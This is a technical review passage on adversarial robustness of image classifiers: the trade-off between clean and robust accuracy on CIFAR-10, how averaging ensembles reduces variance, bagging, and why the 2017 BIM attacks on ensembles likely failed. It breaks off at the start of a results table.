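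Equal weighting raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, whereas Generalist++ improved both. The 6.8-point robustness gain on the larger network is probably overstated, because the PGD baseline is weak. The PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 of Wang, Ye and colleagues had almost the same clean accuracy as that baseline and scored 50.96% under AutoAttack. Generalist++ beats that network by 3.5 points on clean images and 2.0 points under AutoAttack.

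Averaging the weights over time may account for some of the remaining gain in robustness, since it raised the robustness of ordinary PGD training by six points in Pan's experiments. Averaging alone is less likely to explain the clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues list a network closely related to ResNet-18, trained with PGD and averaged weights, with 83.50% accuracy on clean images and 49.89% under AutoAttack. Generalist++ scores 5.6 points higher on clean images and 3.8 points lower under attack, so for the smaller network it partly trades robustness for clean accuracy.

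### The best single networks on CIFAR-10

The most accurate robust networks are large and trained on far more data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score if a stronger attack becomes known. In April 2026, its leading entry for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was still Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They trained it on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones, and drew the synthetic images from a set of 300 million. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because a ten-step attack on every training image makes each update require nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

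| Network | Extra training data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 (Wang, Ye and colleagues) | None | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-82-8, 79 million weights (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Large vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | Synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

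Wu and colleagues trained the transformer for 10,000 epochs. Its figures come from their own evaluation, and it is not among the leaderboard's top three. The second entry on the leaderboard is the leading network with *MeanSparse* (2024) added after training. This step removes small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, but RobustBench lists 73.10% as its best known robust accuracy. The lower figure comes from an attack that computes its gradients using a smooth approximation of the added step. The apparent gain over the original network was therefore at least partly gradient masking.

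With plentiful data, the weight on the robustness term also has less effect on both accuracies. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 2 to 5 in TRADES, clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points and accuracy under PGD rose by 2.4. Wu and colleagues made the same change for a smaller transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, from 95.21% to 93.39%, but accuracy under AutoAttack did not improve (71.22% before and 70.98% after).

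### A ceiling on robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, leaving E. Converted to accuracy under attack, this remainder implies a ceiling of about 90%. They estimate that getting there would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

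The ceiling probably comes from the images themselves. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Based on the human answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. Some of these clearly showed a different class. Without these invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack would be 79.49%.

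This qualifies the argument from separated classes. Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels in CIFAR-10 are more than 2ε apart, but an attack can create a new image that convincingly shows another class. The human study was small, and the participants knew its purpose, so the share of such images is uncertain. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also produce such images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to label a recognisable deer as a horse, which could reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

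### How much of the clean loss is avoidable

Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary network, trained only on labelled images, had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, about 8 points higher than early PGD-trained networks. Compared with that ordinary network, the network at the top of the leaderboard is 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, and Wu and colleagues' transformer is half a point more accurate. The levels of robustness reached so far at 8/255 therefore do not require the eight-point loss of clean accuracy.

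That comparison favours adversarial training, because the robust networks are much larger and were trained on far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network at about 100%, which leaves a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points. Some of the ordinary networks behind that figure may also have had advantages, so this comparison is not controlled either. The experiment with 500,000 unlabelled images is the closest to a controlled comparison. Both kinds of training used the same data, and the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Synthetic datasets hundreds of times larger have probably reduced the loss further, but measuring what remains would require training an ordinary network of the same design on the same synthetic images.

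More data alone could therefore have avoided at least two-fifths of the early loss, and changes to the training method can recover a few points even without more data. An ensemble of ordinary networks could use the extra data too. The unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training by 1.2 points, so the extra data would narrow the ensemble's lead on clean images by less than the adversarially trained network gains.

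## Why averaging networks raises clean accuracy

Two networks with the same design and training images still disagree on some test images, because each training run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order. Averaging several networks cancels part of this random variation, and that cancellation accounts for more than half of the 2017 ensemble's lead on clean images. Averaging cannot correct an error that most of the networks make, and such errors are common on CIFAR-10.

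### The variance of an average

If we repeated an experiment many times, each time with a fresh training set of the same size, the probability that one network assigns to the true class of a given test image would vary between repetitions, with variance σ². Two members of the same ensemble learn from the same data, so their probabilities would tend to rise and fall together, with correlation r.

The variance of the sum of n such probabilities is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

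nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

Dividing the sum by n turns it into an average and divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

With ten members, the variance is 0.1σ² if r = 0 and 0.55σ² if r = 0.5. Adding members cannot reduce the variance below rσ². At r = 0.5, it is 0.6σ² with five members and 0.505σ² with a hundred. Strauss and colleagues note that ensembles with fewer than ten members sometimes did just as well.

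The mean squared error of a prediction is its variance plus its squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average prediction over all repetitions and the correct value. An average of ten networks has the same expected prediction as one network, so it has the same bias.

### Loss, accuracy and votes

Averaging probabilities also helps with the cross-entropy loss. The function −log is convex, which means that its graph lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. Jensen's inequality for convex functions then gives, for members that assign probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the true class,

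−log((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n) ≤ (−log p₁ − … − log pₙ)/n

The ensemble's loss on any image is therefore at most the mean loss of its members, and the two are equal only if all members give the true class the same probability. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The ensemble gives it the average probability, 0.5, so its loss is 0.69.

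Accuracy has no such guarantee, because one confident member that is wrong can outweigh two hesitant members that are right.

If eleven members vote between two classes and their errors are independent, the vote can be much more accurate than any one member. When each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. But voting also strengthens a wrong answer if each member is more likely to give it. On an image where each member has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority has a 24.7% chance, which is worse than a single member.

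### Shared errors on CIFAR-10

In 2017, an ensemble of ten networks reached a clean accuracy of 84.5%, compared with an average of 79.8% for the single networks. Averaging reduced the error rate from 20.2% to 15.5%, or by less than a quarter, while independent errors would have left an error rate of about 1%. Independent errors would be even easier to outvote with ten classes than with two, because the wrong votes would be split among nine classes.

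Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured how often networks misclassify the same images. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks from different random weights. A single network misclassified 22.9% of the test images, and all four misclassified the same 10.1%. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about 0.3%. On another 9.2% of the images, at least one network was right but their averaged prediction was wrong, so the ensemble's error rate was 19.3%.

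Some images are harder than others, perhaps because the object is partly hidden or resembles another class. Networks with the same architecture and training data tend to fail on the same hard images, even when they start from independent random weights. The expected prediction on these images is wrong, so adding members to the ensemble does not help.

### Bagging compared with random initial weights

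In 2017, the bagged ensemble was 0.3 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the ensemble that relied on random weights alone. Resampling made the individual networks 1.7 points less accurate. Averaging recovered most of that loss, adding 6.0 points with bagging and 4.6 without it, evidently because the bagged networks differed more. On MNIST, the bagged ensemble misclassified 73 digits and the other ensemble 58. The differences between the ensembles are small on both datasets, and chance could explain much of them.

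Lee and colleagues found larger losses. They compared ensembles whose members differed in their initial weights, in their resampled training data, or in both. The ensembles have four members on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet. The 2017 bagged ensemble belongs in the last column of the table because its members had different initial weights as well as resampled training data.

| Dataset and network | Single network | Different weights | Resampled data | Both |
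|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.06% | 80.72% | 78.40% | 78.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.19% | 66.51% | 62.11% | 61.73% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.79% | 59.94% | 57.46% | 57.39% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.90% | 64.08% | 55.02% | 60.51% |

Ensembles whose networks differed only in their initial weights gave the best result in every row. In the last row, the ensemble with resampled data and identical initial weights is almost four points worse than one network trained on all the data, although Lee and colleagues write that all the ensembles beat their single networks. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) describes doing worse than a single network as a general risk of bagging deep networks.

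Lee and colleagues tested whether the drop in accuracy came from the missing images or the repeated ones. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about as many as a resampled set contains. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with resampling, so the missing images were the main cause.

On CIFAR-10, resampling lowered their ensemble's accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 0.3 in 2017. Ensemble size may explain part of the difference. Resampling makes the members weaker, which lowers accuracy even in a small ensemble, but it also makes them differ more, which helps more as members are added. The networks and training schedules also differed, so the comparison is rough.

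#### Why resampling helps other classifiers more

Bagging is a general technique that Breiman thought improved accuracy because the underlying method was unstable, meaning that small changes to the training data changed its predictions considerably. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) tests a close variant of bagging, which draws smaller samples without replacement, on classifiers that infer causes of death from interviews with relatives. The variant made unstable classifiers more stable but could make stable ones less so, because using a finite number of random samples adds noise. The paper also cites a proof by Buja and Stuetzle that, for one family of statistics, bagging often lowers variance but always raises bias.

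*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) explains why deep networks gain less from bagging. Some methods always reach the same solution from the same data, so resampling is a good way to make the members of an ensemble differ. Neural networks differ even without resampling, because their loss has many local minima and different random initial weights lead training to different ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initial weights and shuffled data were enough to produce a good ensemble, and that bagging made performance worse.

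The images lost in resampling explain only part of why bagging does not help. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from resampling over simpler ensembles. The two findings are consistent if missing data makes bagging harmful and the variety it adds is mostly redundant once the members have different random weights.

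Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement between networks comes from changing the training data and how much from changing the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They made ten altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained ten networks on each, using different seeds. They measured disagreement as the entropy (spread) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is zero when all networks give the same probabilities. Changing the data added about 0.21 times as much disagreement as changing the seeds. The ratio was between 0.42 and 0.55 on ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions and news articles.

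Jain and Bates give every training image a random positive weight, whereas ordinary bagging leaves some images out. Reweighting still lowered accuracy. Members trained on the original data averaged 83% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 89%. Members trained on reweighted data averaged 80%, and ensembles of ten members that shared one set of image weights averaged 88%. Jain and Bates do not report the accuracy of an ensemble that averages over different reweighted datasets, which would have been closer to bagging.

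Their ratio also gives a rough estimate of r. If the two sources of disagreement add like variances, networks that share their training data have a correlation of about 0.21/1.21, or 0.17, on CIFAR-10. Averaging ten of them would then remove about three-quarters of the variance. The error rate fell by only about a third, from 17% to 11%, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from bias.

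Researchers now often average networks without resampling the training data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which combines networks used to study other models' internal features, calls this "naive bagging". It trains each network on the same data but from different initial weights, partly because storing resampled versions of datasets with millions or billions of examples is impractical.

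### Averaging adversarially trained networks

Averaging can recover the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training only to the extent that the drop comes from variance rather than bias. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the drop comes entirely from bias. Ten adversarially trained classifiers would all rely on the strong feature and be wrong on the same 5% of inputs, so averaging them would not help.

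In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured bias and variance in real networks. They repeatedly split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves and trained a wide network on each, using ten-step PGD with perturbation budgets from 0 to 20/255. They estimated the variance from how much networks trained on different halves varied, then subtracted it from the mean squared error on clean test images to get the squared bias.

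The bias rose steadily with the training budget and was the larger part of the error. The variance rose and then fell. It peaked near the budget at which the network could no longer fit its training images under attack, defined as the smallest budget with a training error above 2%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The large bias is surprising because at smaller budgets these networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, even under attack. Models that fit this closely usually have low bias and high variance. Here, networks trained on different data tended to make similar errors on new images.

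Averaging can remove only variance, and it cannot remove all of the variance when the ensemble's members share a training set. Yu and colleagues found that stopping training early reduced variance and improved clean performance at small budgets, but slightly raised bias. They concluded that reducing variance further would have a limited effect.

The 2017 figures look more favourable to averaging. Going from one network to a bagged ensemble raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points with adversarial training (from 77.12% to 83.20%) and by 4.3 points without it. Averaging therefore cut the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training by about two-thirds. Strauss and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the individual adversarially trained members. If resampling weakened them as it weakened the ordinary members, averaging raised accuracy by more than 6.1 points.

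These results are consistent if Strauss and colleagues trained with a small perturbation budget, as their network's poor accuracy under FGSM suggests. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, variance was still rising at small budgets, so adversarial training added some error that averaging could remove. At larger budgets, variance falls while bias keeps growing, so an ensemble should recover a smaller share of the loss. This explanation is tentative because the 2017 networks were much smaller and trained on one-step perturbations, and squared error does not translate directly into accuracy.

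At a budget of 8/255, Yu and colleagues found two better ways to reduce the bias. Adversarial pretraining on other data mainly reduced the bias, while adding unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance. Combining them lowered the bias further and also lowered the clean error. Widening the network beyond a certain point made little difference to the bias.

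## Why averaged networks resist FGSM and BIM

Averaging networks that started from different random weights cancels some of their errors on clean images. It also cancels some of what makes each network easy to attack, so an ensemble of undefended networks is somewhat harder to fool than one of its members. But this protection is limited, and the bagged ensemble's 92% score under BIM on MNIST probably also reflects weaknesses in the attack.

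### What averaging removes

Suppose each member is linear and gives an image x the score w·x, which is positive when the member chooses the correct class. Each weight is the sum of a shared part, which every member learns from the same data, and noise from that member's own random initialization. Each image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST. The shared part is 0.01 at some pixels and −0.01 at the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03.

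FGSM is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier. It lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the noise helps the attacker by making the weights larger. The average absolute weight is 0.0253, about two and a half times the shared part alone. With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers one member's score by

0.1 × 784 × 0.0253 ≈ 1.98

Averaging ten members leaves the shared part at 0.01 but cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.03/√10, or 0.0095. The average absolute weight falls to 0.0114, so the attack lowers the averaged score by about 0.90. Adding more members reduces the noise further but doesn't change the shared part, so the attack always lowers the score by at least 0.1 × 784 × 0.01, or 0.78.

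If the shared part gives an unperturbed image a score of 1, an attack with ε = 0.1 typically fools a single member but fails against the average of ten. An attack with ε = 0.12 lowers the averaged score by 1.07 and succeeds. Averaging ten members multiplies the ε an attacker needs by about 2.2, and averaging any number multiplies it by at most 2.5.

The effect of an attack also depends on which weights the attacker used to compute it:

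| Attack computed from | Model attacked | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| One member | The same member | 1.98 |
| One member | Another member | 0.20 |
| One member | Average of ten | 0.38 |
| Average of ten | Average of ten | 0.90 |
| Average of ten | An eleventh member | 0.56 |

An attack on one member mostly exploits noise specific to that member. Compared with that attack, an attack on the average of ten members does more than twice as much damage to the ensemble and nearly three times as much to a new member, because averaging removes noise from the attack direction as well as from the classifier.

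### Transfer between networks

Research on transfer attacks supports the idea of a shared part. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data, and so share many weaknesses. They perturbed MNIST digits to fool a maxout network, whose units each take the largest of several linear functions, and gave the same digits to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would have matched about 11% of the time.

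Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive an exact rule for linear models when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An attack of length η aimed at weights ŵ lowers the score of another model w by

η·‖w‖·cos(w, ŵ)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and the cosine measures how closely the two weight vectors align. Models with perpendicular weights are unaffected by attacks on each other, and models with parallel weights are equally vulnerable. In the example above, the cosine between two members is about 0.1, and even with the per-pixel budget an attack on one member does about a tenth as much damage to another.

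Hsu and colleagues conclude that variety protects a set of models only if they differ along the direction of the attack. They add that attacking many varied models at once is difficult in practice, partly because it takes so much computation. That may be true of the decision trees in most of their experiments, but an attacker with the weights of ten neural networks needs to compute only ten gradients per step.

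Measurements on ImageNet show that adversarial perturbations are partly shared between networks and partly specific to one. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made perturbations of 16/255 for each of four undefended networks and tested them on the other three. FGSM images made for Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and the others 25–28%. BIM images made for Inception v3 fooled it every time but the others only 16–23% of the time. BIM transferred less well than FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings, which suggests that its extra steps mainly exploit features specific to the network under attack.

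Combining several networks made the attack transfer better, as in the linear example. BIM images made against any one of the other three networks fooled Inception v3 26.7% to 37.8% of the time, while images made against all three together fooled it 72.1% of the time.

### Attacking one member or all ten

Strauss and colleagues attacked their ensembles in two ways. One attack used the gradient of a single member's loss, and the other averaged the loss gradients of all ten members. Their comparison with adversarial training uses the results of the second attack. The table shows the accuracy under each attack for the ensemble that relied only on random initial weights.

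| Attack | Gradient of one member | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 61.00% | 45.17% |
| MNIST, BIM | 65.18% | 88.75% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 45.38% | 33.02% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 52.32% | 68.26% |

As in the linear example, FGSM does more damage when it uses all the members. Averaging their gradients lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points compared with attacking one member. Under BIM, averaging instead raised accuracy by 5 to 24 points. All four kinds of ensemble showed this reversal on both datasets.

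An attacker who knows all ten members' gradients can choose to use only one, so a well-designed attack on the whole ensemble should do at least as well as an attack on one member. On MNIST, the ensemble labelled 8,875 digits correctly under the averaged BIM attack and 6,518 under the one-member attack. So for at least 2,357 of the 10,000 test digits, the averaged attack missed a harmful perturbation that the one-member attack found within the same budget.

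The one-member attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy only from 99.4% to 65%, while a single undefended network scored 9% on BIM images made for it, so much of the damage did not transfer. But fooling one member out of ten can seldom change the average on a digit that the other nine label confidently, so most of the 34-point fall must have come from damage to members whose gradients the attack never used.

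### Steps that cancel

Strauss and colleagues call the reversal surprising and suggest that each member's gradient may lead towards a different local maximum of the loss, so that the members' contributions "block each other" in later steps. This could not happen under FGSM, which takes only one step.

Later work on attacks fits this idea. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) treats the variation between members' gradients as an obstacle for the attacker and proposes an iterative attack that reduces that variation. The attack is designed to make perturbations transfer to other networks, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on the ensemble itself.

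The step size would have made any such blocking worse, because eight steps of ε/8 reach the edge of the budget only if they all go in the same direction. On MNIST, one reversal leaves a pixel 0.15 from where it started instead of 0.20, two leave it at 0.10, and four return it to its original value. If the direction were random at every step, the average distance would be 0.055, little more than a quarter of the budget. With longer steps, the attack would have had spare steps to make up for a reversal.

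The one-member attack had the same step size, so this limit can explain the gap only if the averaged gradient changed sign more often. That is plausible at pixels where the members' gradients nearly cancel, since a small change in one member's gradient could flip the sign of the average. Strauss and colleagues do not report how far the pixels moved, a measurement that would have tested this directly.

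Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that steadier directions help the attack. They add momentum to BIM by accumulating the gradients from earlier steps and moving each pixel by the sign of the running total. Successive steps then point in more similar directions, which they note makes the final perturbation larger in Euclidean length. When they attacked three ImageNet networks using the average of their losses, momentum raised the success rate in all four combinations of networks they tried, by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

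In the same experiments by Dong and colleagues, however, plain BIM on the averaged losses succeeded on 93.8–98.2% of images, even though its ten steps of ε/10 also added up to only ε. Their ε was about three times the 0.02 used for BIM on CIFAR-10, and their ensembles had three members instead of ten. Even so, neither a tight step budget nor averaging the losses is enough on its own to make an attack fail.

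### The choice of loss

Write pₖ for the probability that member k gives to the true class, and Jₖ = −log pₖ for that member's loss. An ensemble that averages the probabilities of n members has the loss

J = −log((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇J = (p₁∇J₁ + … + pₙ∇Jₙ) / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

This is a weighted average of the members' loss gradients, and each member's weight is its probability for the true class. Strauss and colleagues instead gave every member equal weight:

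(∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₙ)/n

The ensemble's gradient differs most from the unweighted average of its members' gradients when some members are already fooled. A fooled member assigns the true class a probability pₖ close to zero, so it has almost no weight in the ensemble's gradient. But its loss is steep, so it has a large influence on the unweighted average.

For example, an ensemble might have three members that assign a single input value to one of two classes. One member is fooled and gives the true class a probability of 0.01, while the other two are correct and each give it 0.99. Raising the input value by one unit lowers the fooled member's logit for the true class (the score that a network converts into a probability) by 1 and raises each of the other two members' logits for that class by 1.

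The slope of a member's loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − pₖ, which is 0.99 for the fooled member and 0.01 for each correct one. The sum of the three loss gradients is therefore

0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97

The gradient is positive, so the attack raises the input value. That increases the loss of the member that is already wrong and makes the other two more confident in the right answer. The ensemble's average probability for the true class starts at 0.663 and approaches two-thirds as the value rises, so the ensemble stays correct however many steps the attack takes in this direction.

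The ensemble's own gradient also multiplies each slope by pₖ. The fooled member contributes 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the two correct members contribute −2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0198. The total is negative, so the attack lowers the input value, which reduces the confidence of the two correct members. After a fall of about 4.6 units, both assign the true class a probability below 0.5, and the ensemble is wrong even though the first member is now right.

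This example is an illustration, not a finding about the 2017 experiments. Real gradients have hundreds or thousands of entries, the members will rarely be so neatly opposed, and Strauss and colleagues do not report the members' probabilities during an attack. Still, the example suggests why averaging gradients might work for FGSM and fail for BIM. On most clean images nearly every member is right, so the pₖ are all close to 1 and the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. They diverge only after the first steps have fooled some members but not others.

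#### Other losses for attacking an ensemble

The gradients of the ensemble's own loss can also be close to zero if every member is very confident. A sign attack ignores a gradient's size, but if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, there is no sign to follow. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) raise this concern in *Strength in Numbers* about ensembles that convert each member's logits to probabilities before averaging.

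Dong and colleagues partly avoid the problem by averaging the members' logits and computing one loss from the average. Every member then has the same influence, however confident it is. In the three-member example, this attack also lowers the input value, and its gradient is about twelve times as large as that of the ensemble's own loss (0.059 against 0.005).

On ImageNet, where the attacked ensembles had three members, Dong and colleagues compared the choices directly.

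| What the attack averages | Success of BIM on the ensemble |
|---|---|
| The members' losses | 93.8–98.2% |
| The members' probabilities | 95.1–99.9% |
| The members' logits | 99.5–99.8% |

Averaging the losses was the weakest choice for every combination of networks, but it was only one to two points weaker than averaging the probabilities. A difference that small would not account for the 24-point gap on MNIST. The choice of loss may matter more with ten members, smaller budgets or steps that cancel, but the figures published in 2017 are not enough to tell.

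Grefenstette and colleagues tried several attack losses on an adversarially trained ensemble of four. They used the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, which does not flatten when a member becomes confident. Averaging this gap over the members gave a slightly stronger attack than picking one member at random for each step, and a much stronger one than using only the member with the largest loss. Averaging over members can therefore work well, and the problem in the three-member example comes from cross-entropy, which gives a fooled member 99 times the influence of a correct one.

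### The twelve-network ensemble

Three years before the 2017 study, Goodfellow and colleagues had tested whether averaging many networks could eliminate adversarial examples. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and attacked the ensemble with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the perturbed digits, and still misclassified 87.9% when they computed the perturbations from only one member. A single maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% under its own attack, so averaging twelve gave no visible protection.

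The 2017 ensemble with random initial weights had an error rate of 54.8% under FGSM on MNIST, although its attacker had a larger budget of 0.3. Strauss and colleagues cite the paper with this earlier result but do not discuss the disagreement. Both ensembles got their variety from random seeds and had about the same number of members, so the difference probably comes from the networks or the size of the attack.

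The maxout networks may have had more in common. If the shared part in the linear example is 0.03 and the noise 0.01, instead of the other way round, the attack lowers the score by 2.35 whether the target is one member or the average of any number of members. An attack made for one member then lowers another's score by almost as much. The twelve-network results fit this case, since attacking one member was nearly as effective as attacking them all. In the 2017 ensemble, attacking one member with FGSM was 16 points less effective than attacking them all.

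The networks also differed in how well a single gradient predicts their behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the FGSM direction and found that one maxout network's class scores changed in long straight segments. One gradient therefore predicts such a network's scores well even at a distance of 0.25. The single convolutional networks of Strauss and colleagues misclassified 62% of digits under FGSM at 0.3 but 91% under BIM at 0.2, so FGSM was clearly missing harmful perturbations even without averaging. Some of the 2017 ensemble's apparent resistance to FGSM may therefore be due to a weakness of FGSM on that architecture.

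A third possibility is that ε = 0.25 was far more than an attacker needed to fool a single maxout network. If a quarter of that budget was already enough, averaging might double the budget needed and still prevent few errors at ε = 0.25. Tests at several budgets would show whether this happened, but Goodfellow and colleagues report only one for the ensemble.

The choice of loss is a less likely explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues do not specify how they combined the twelve networks. But FGSM takes its gradient at the clean image, which on MNIST nearly every network classifies correctly, so the unweighted and weighted gradients would have been almost the same.

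Whichever explanation is right, the protection from averaging depends heavily on the networks. In the 2017 experiments, it also varied with how much the members differed. Under FGSM on MNIST, the ensemble with random initial weights was 7 points more accurate than a single network of the same kind. The bagged ensemble, whose members also differed in their training data, was 17 points more accurate than its members.

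### Warning signs of a failed attack

When an attack leaves a classifier with high accuracy, either the classifier is robust or the attack has failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe five results that suggest the attack has failed, because a working attack should not produce them. For example, a larger perturbation budget should never reduce an attack's success, because the attacker can still use any smaller perturbation. Carlini and colleagues repeat most of these checks in their guide and add others, such as doubling the number of attack steps.

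These signs proved useful in practice. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

The table applies the checks to the BIM results for the 2017 ensembles.

| Warning sign | 2017 ensembles |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Present in every case, but FGSM had one and a half times the budget |
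| An attack with less information beats one with more | Present in all eight comparisons, at equal budgets |
| A larger budget does not increase success | Unknown: one budget per attack |
| An attack with no limit still fails on some images | Unknown |
| Random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed | Unknown |
| More steps increase success | Unknown: eight steps only |

The first sign is only suggestive because the perturbation budgets were unequal. Running FGSM at ε = 0.2 on the MNIST ensemble would have made the comparison fair, and an accuracy below 88.75% would have been enough to show that BIM was failing.

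The second sign is much stronger evidence. Athalye and colleagues state it for attacks that do not use gradients. The one-member attack does use them, but the same reasoning applies because the attack on all ten members had access to all the same information. The success of the one-member attack shows that BIM with averaged gradients was far from the worst case.

The published settings support the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255. The 2017 attack took eight steps, each smaller than 1/255, and always started from the unperturbed image. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one run from random starting points and report that ten or more have worked well. They answer the objection that longer attacks take too much computation by arguing that few realistic attackers could run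 100 steps but not 1,000.

The signs do not show a fault in the ensemble's gradient. Athalye and colleagues trace unusable gradients to non-differentiable operations, randomness when the classifier runs, and very long chains of computation. Averaging ten ordinary networks introduces none of these, and computing the exact gradient takes only ten backward passes. Gradient masking in a single network is different because training itself bends the loss surface. The likely faults in the 2017 attack were its loss, step size and number of steps, all of which an attacker could change without a new technique. Grefenstette and colleagues, who cite the 2017 study, report that stronger attacks succeed against such ensembles.

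The ensembles might still have been fragile even if they had passed every check. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside a network. The defence shows none of the five signs, but it fails once the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that also show none of the signs. In these defences, one term of the attacker's loss dominates the gradient and leads the attack in a poor direction. The fooled member in the three-member example has a similar effect on the average of the losses.

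Using the same attack settings for both is therefore a poor way to compare an ensemble with one network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) finds that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between defences. Strauss and colleagues used eight steps for both single networks and ensembles of ten. Those steps were enough to cut a single undefended network's accuracy to about 10%, but this is little evidence of how close the attack came to the worst case for the average of ten.

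## The comparison repeated with stronger attacks and adversarially trained ensembles

Eight BIM steps were too few to show how robust the 2017 ensemble was. Grefenstette and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 500 steps. Under a five-step attack, an undefended ensemble again beat one adversarially trained network, but under 500 steps it had almost no robustness. They also trained ensembles adversarially, treating each ensemble as a single model during both attack and training, which made the ensembles more robust than one network of about the same size.

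### How the ranking changes with the length of the attack

The base network was a Wide ResNet, much larger than the 2017 networks. The undefended ensembles contained two or four of these networks, fewer than the 2017 ensemble, and did not use bagging. Their members differed only in their initial weights. The adversarially trained network was trained with equal weight on clean and perturbed images, as in 2017, but its perturbations came from seven BIM steps instead of one FGSM step. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in both training and testing.

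The first test used BIM. The second used an attack that Grefenstette and colleagues call PGD, which replaces the sign of the gradient with the Adam update rule. Adam scales each pixel's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The third test used fixed perturbations made for two other networks, both undefended.

In the table, the rows marked "end" give averages over the last ten evaluations during training. The rows marked "best" give results for networks saved when each reached its highest accuracy under five BIM steps. Only these saved networks were tested with 500-step attacks.

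| Test | One undefended network | Undefended pair | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
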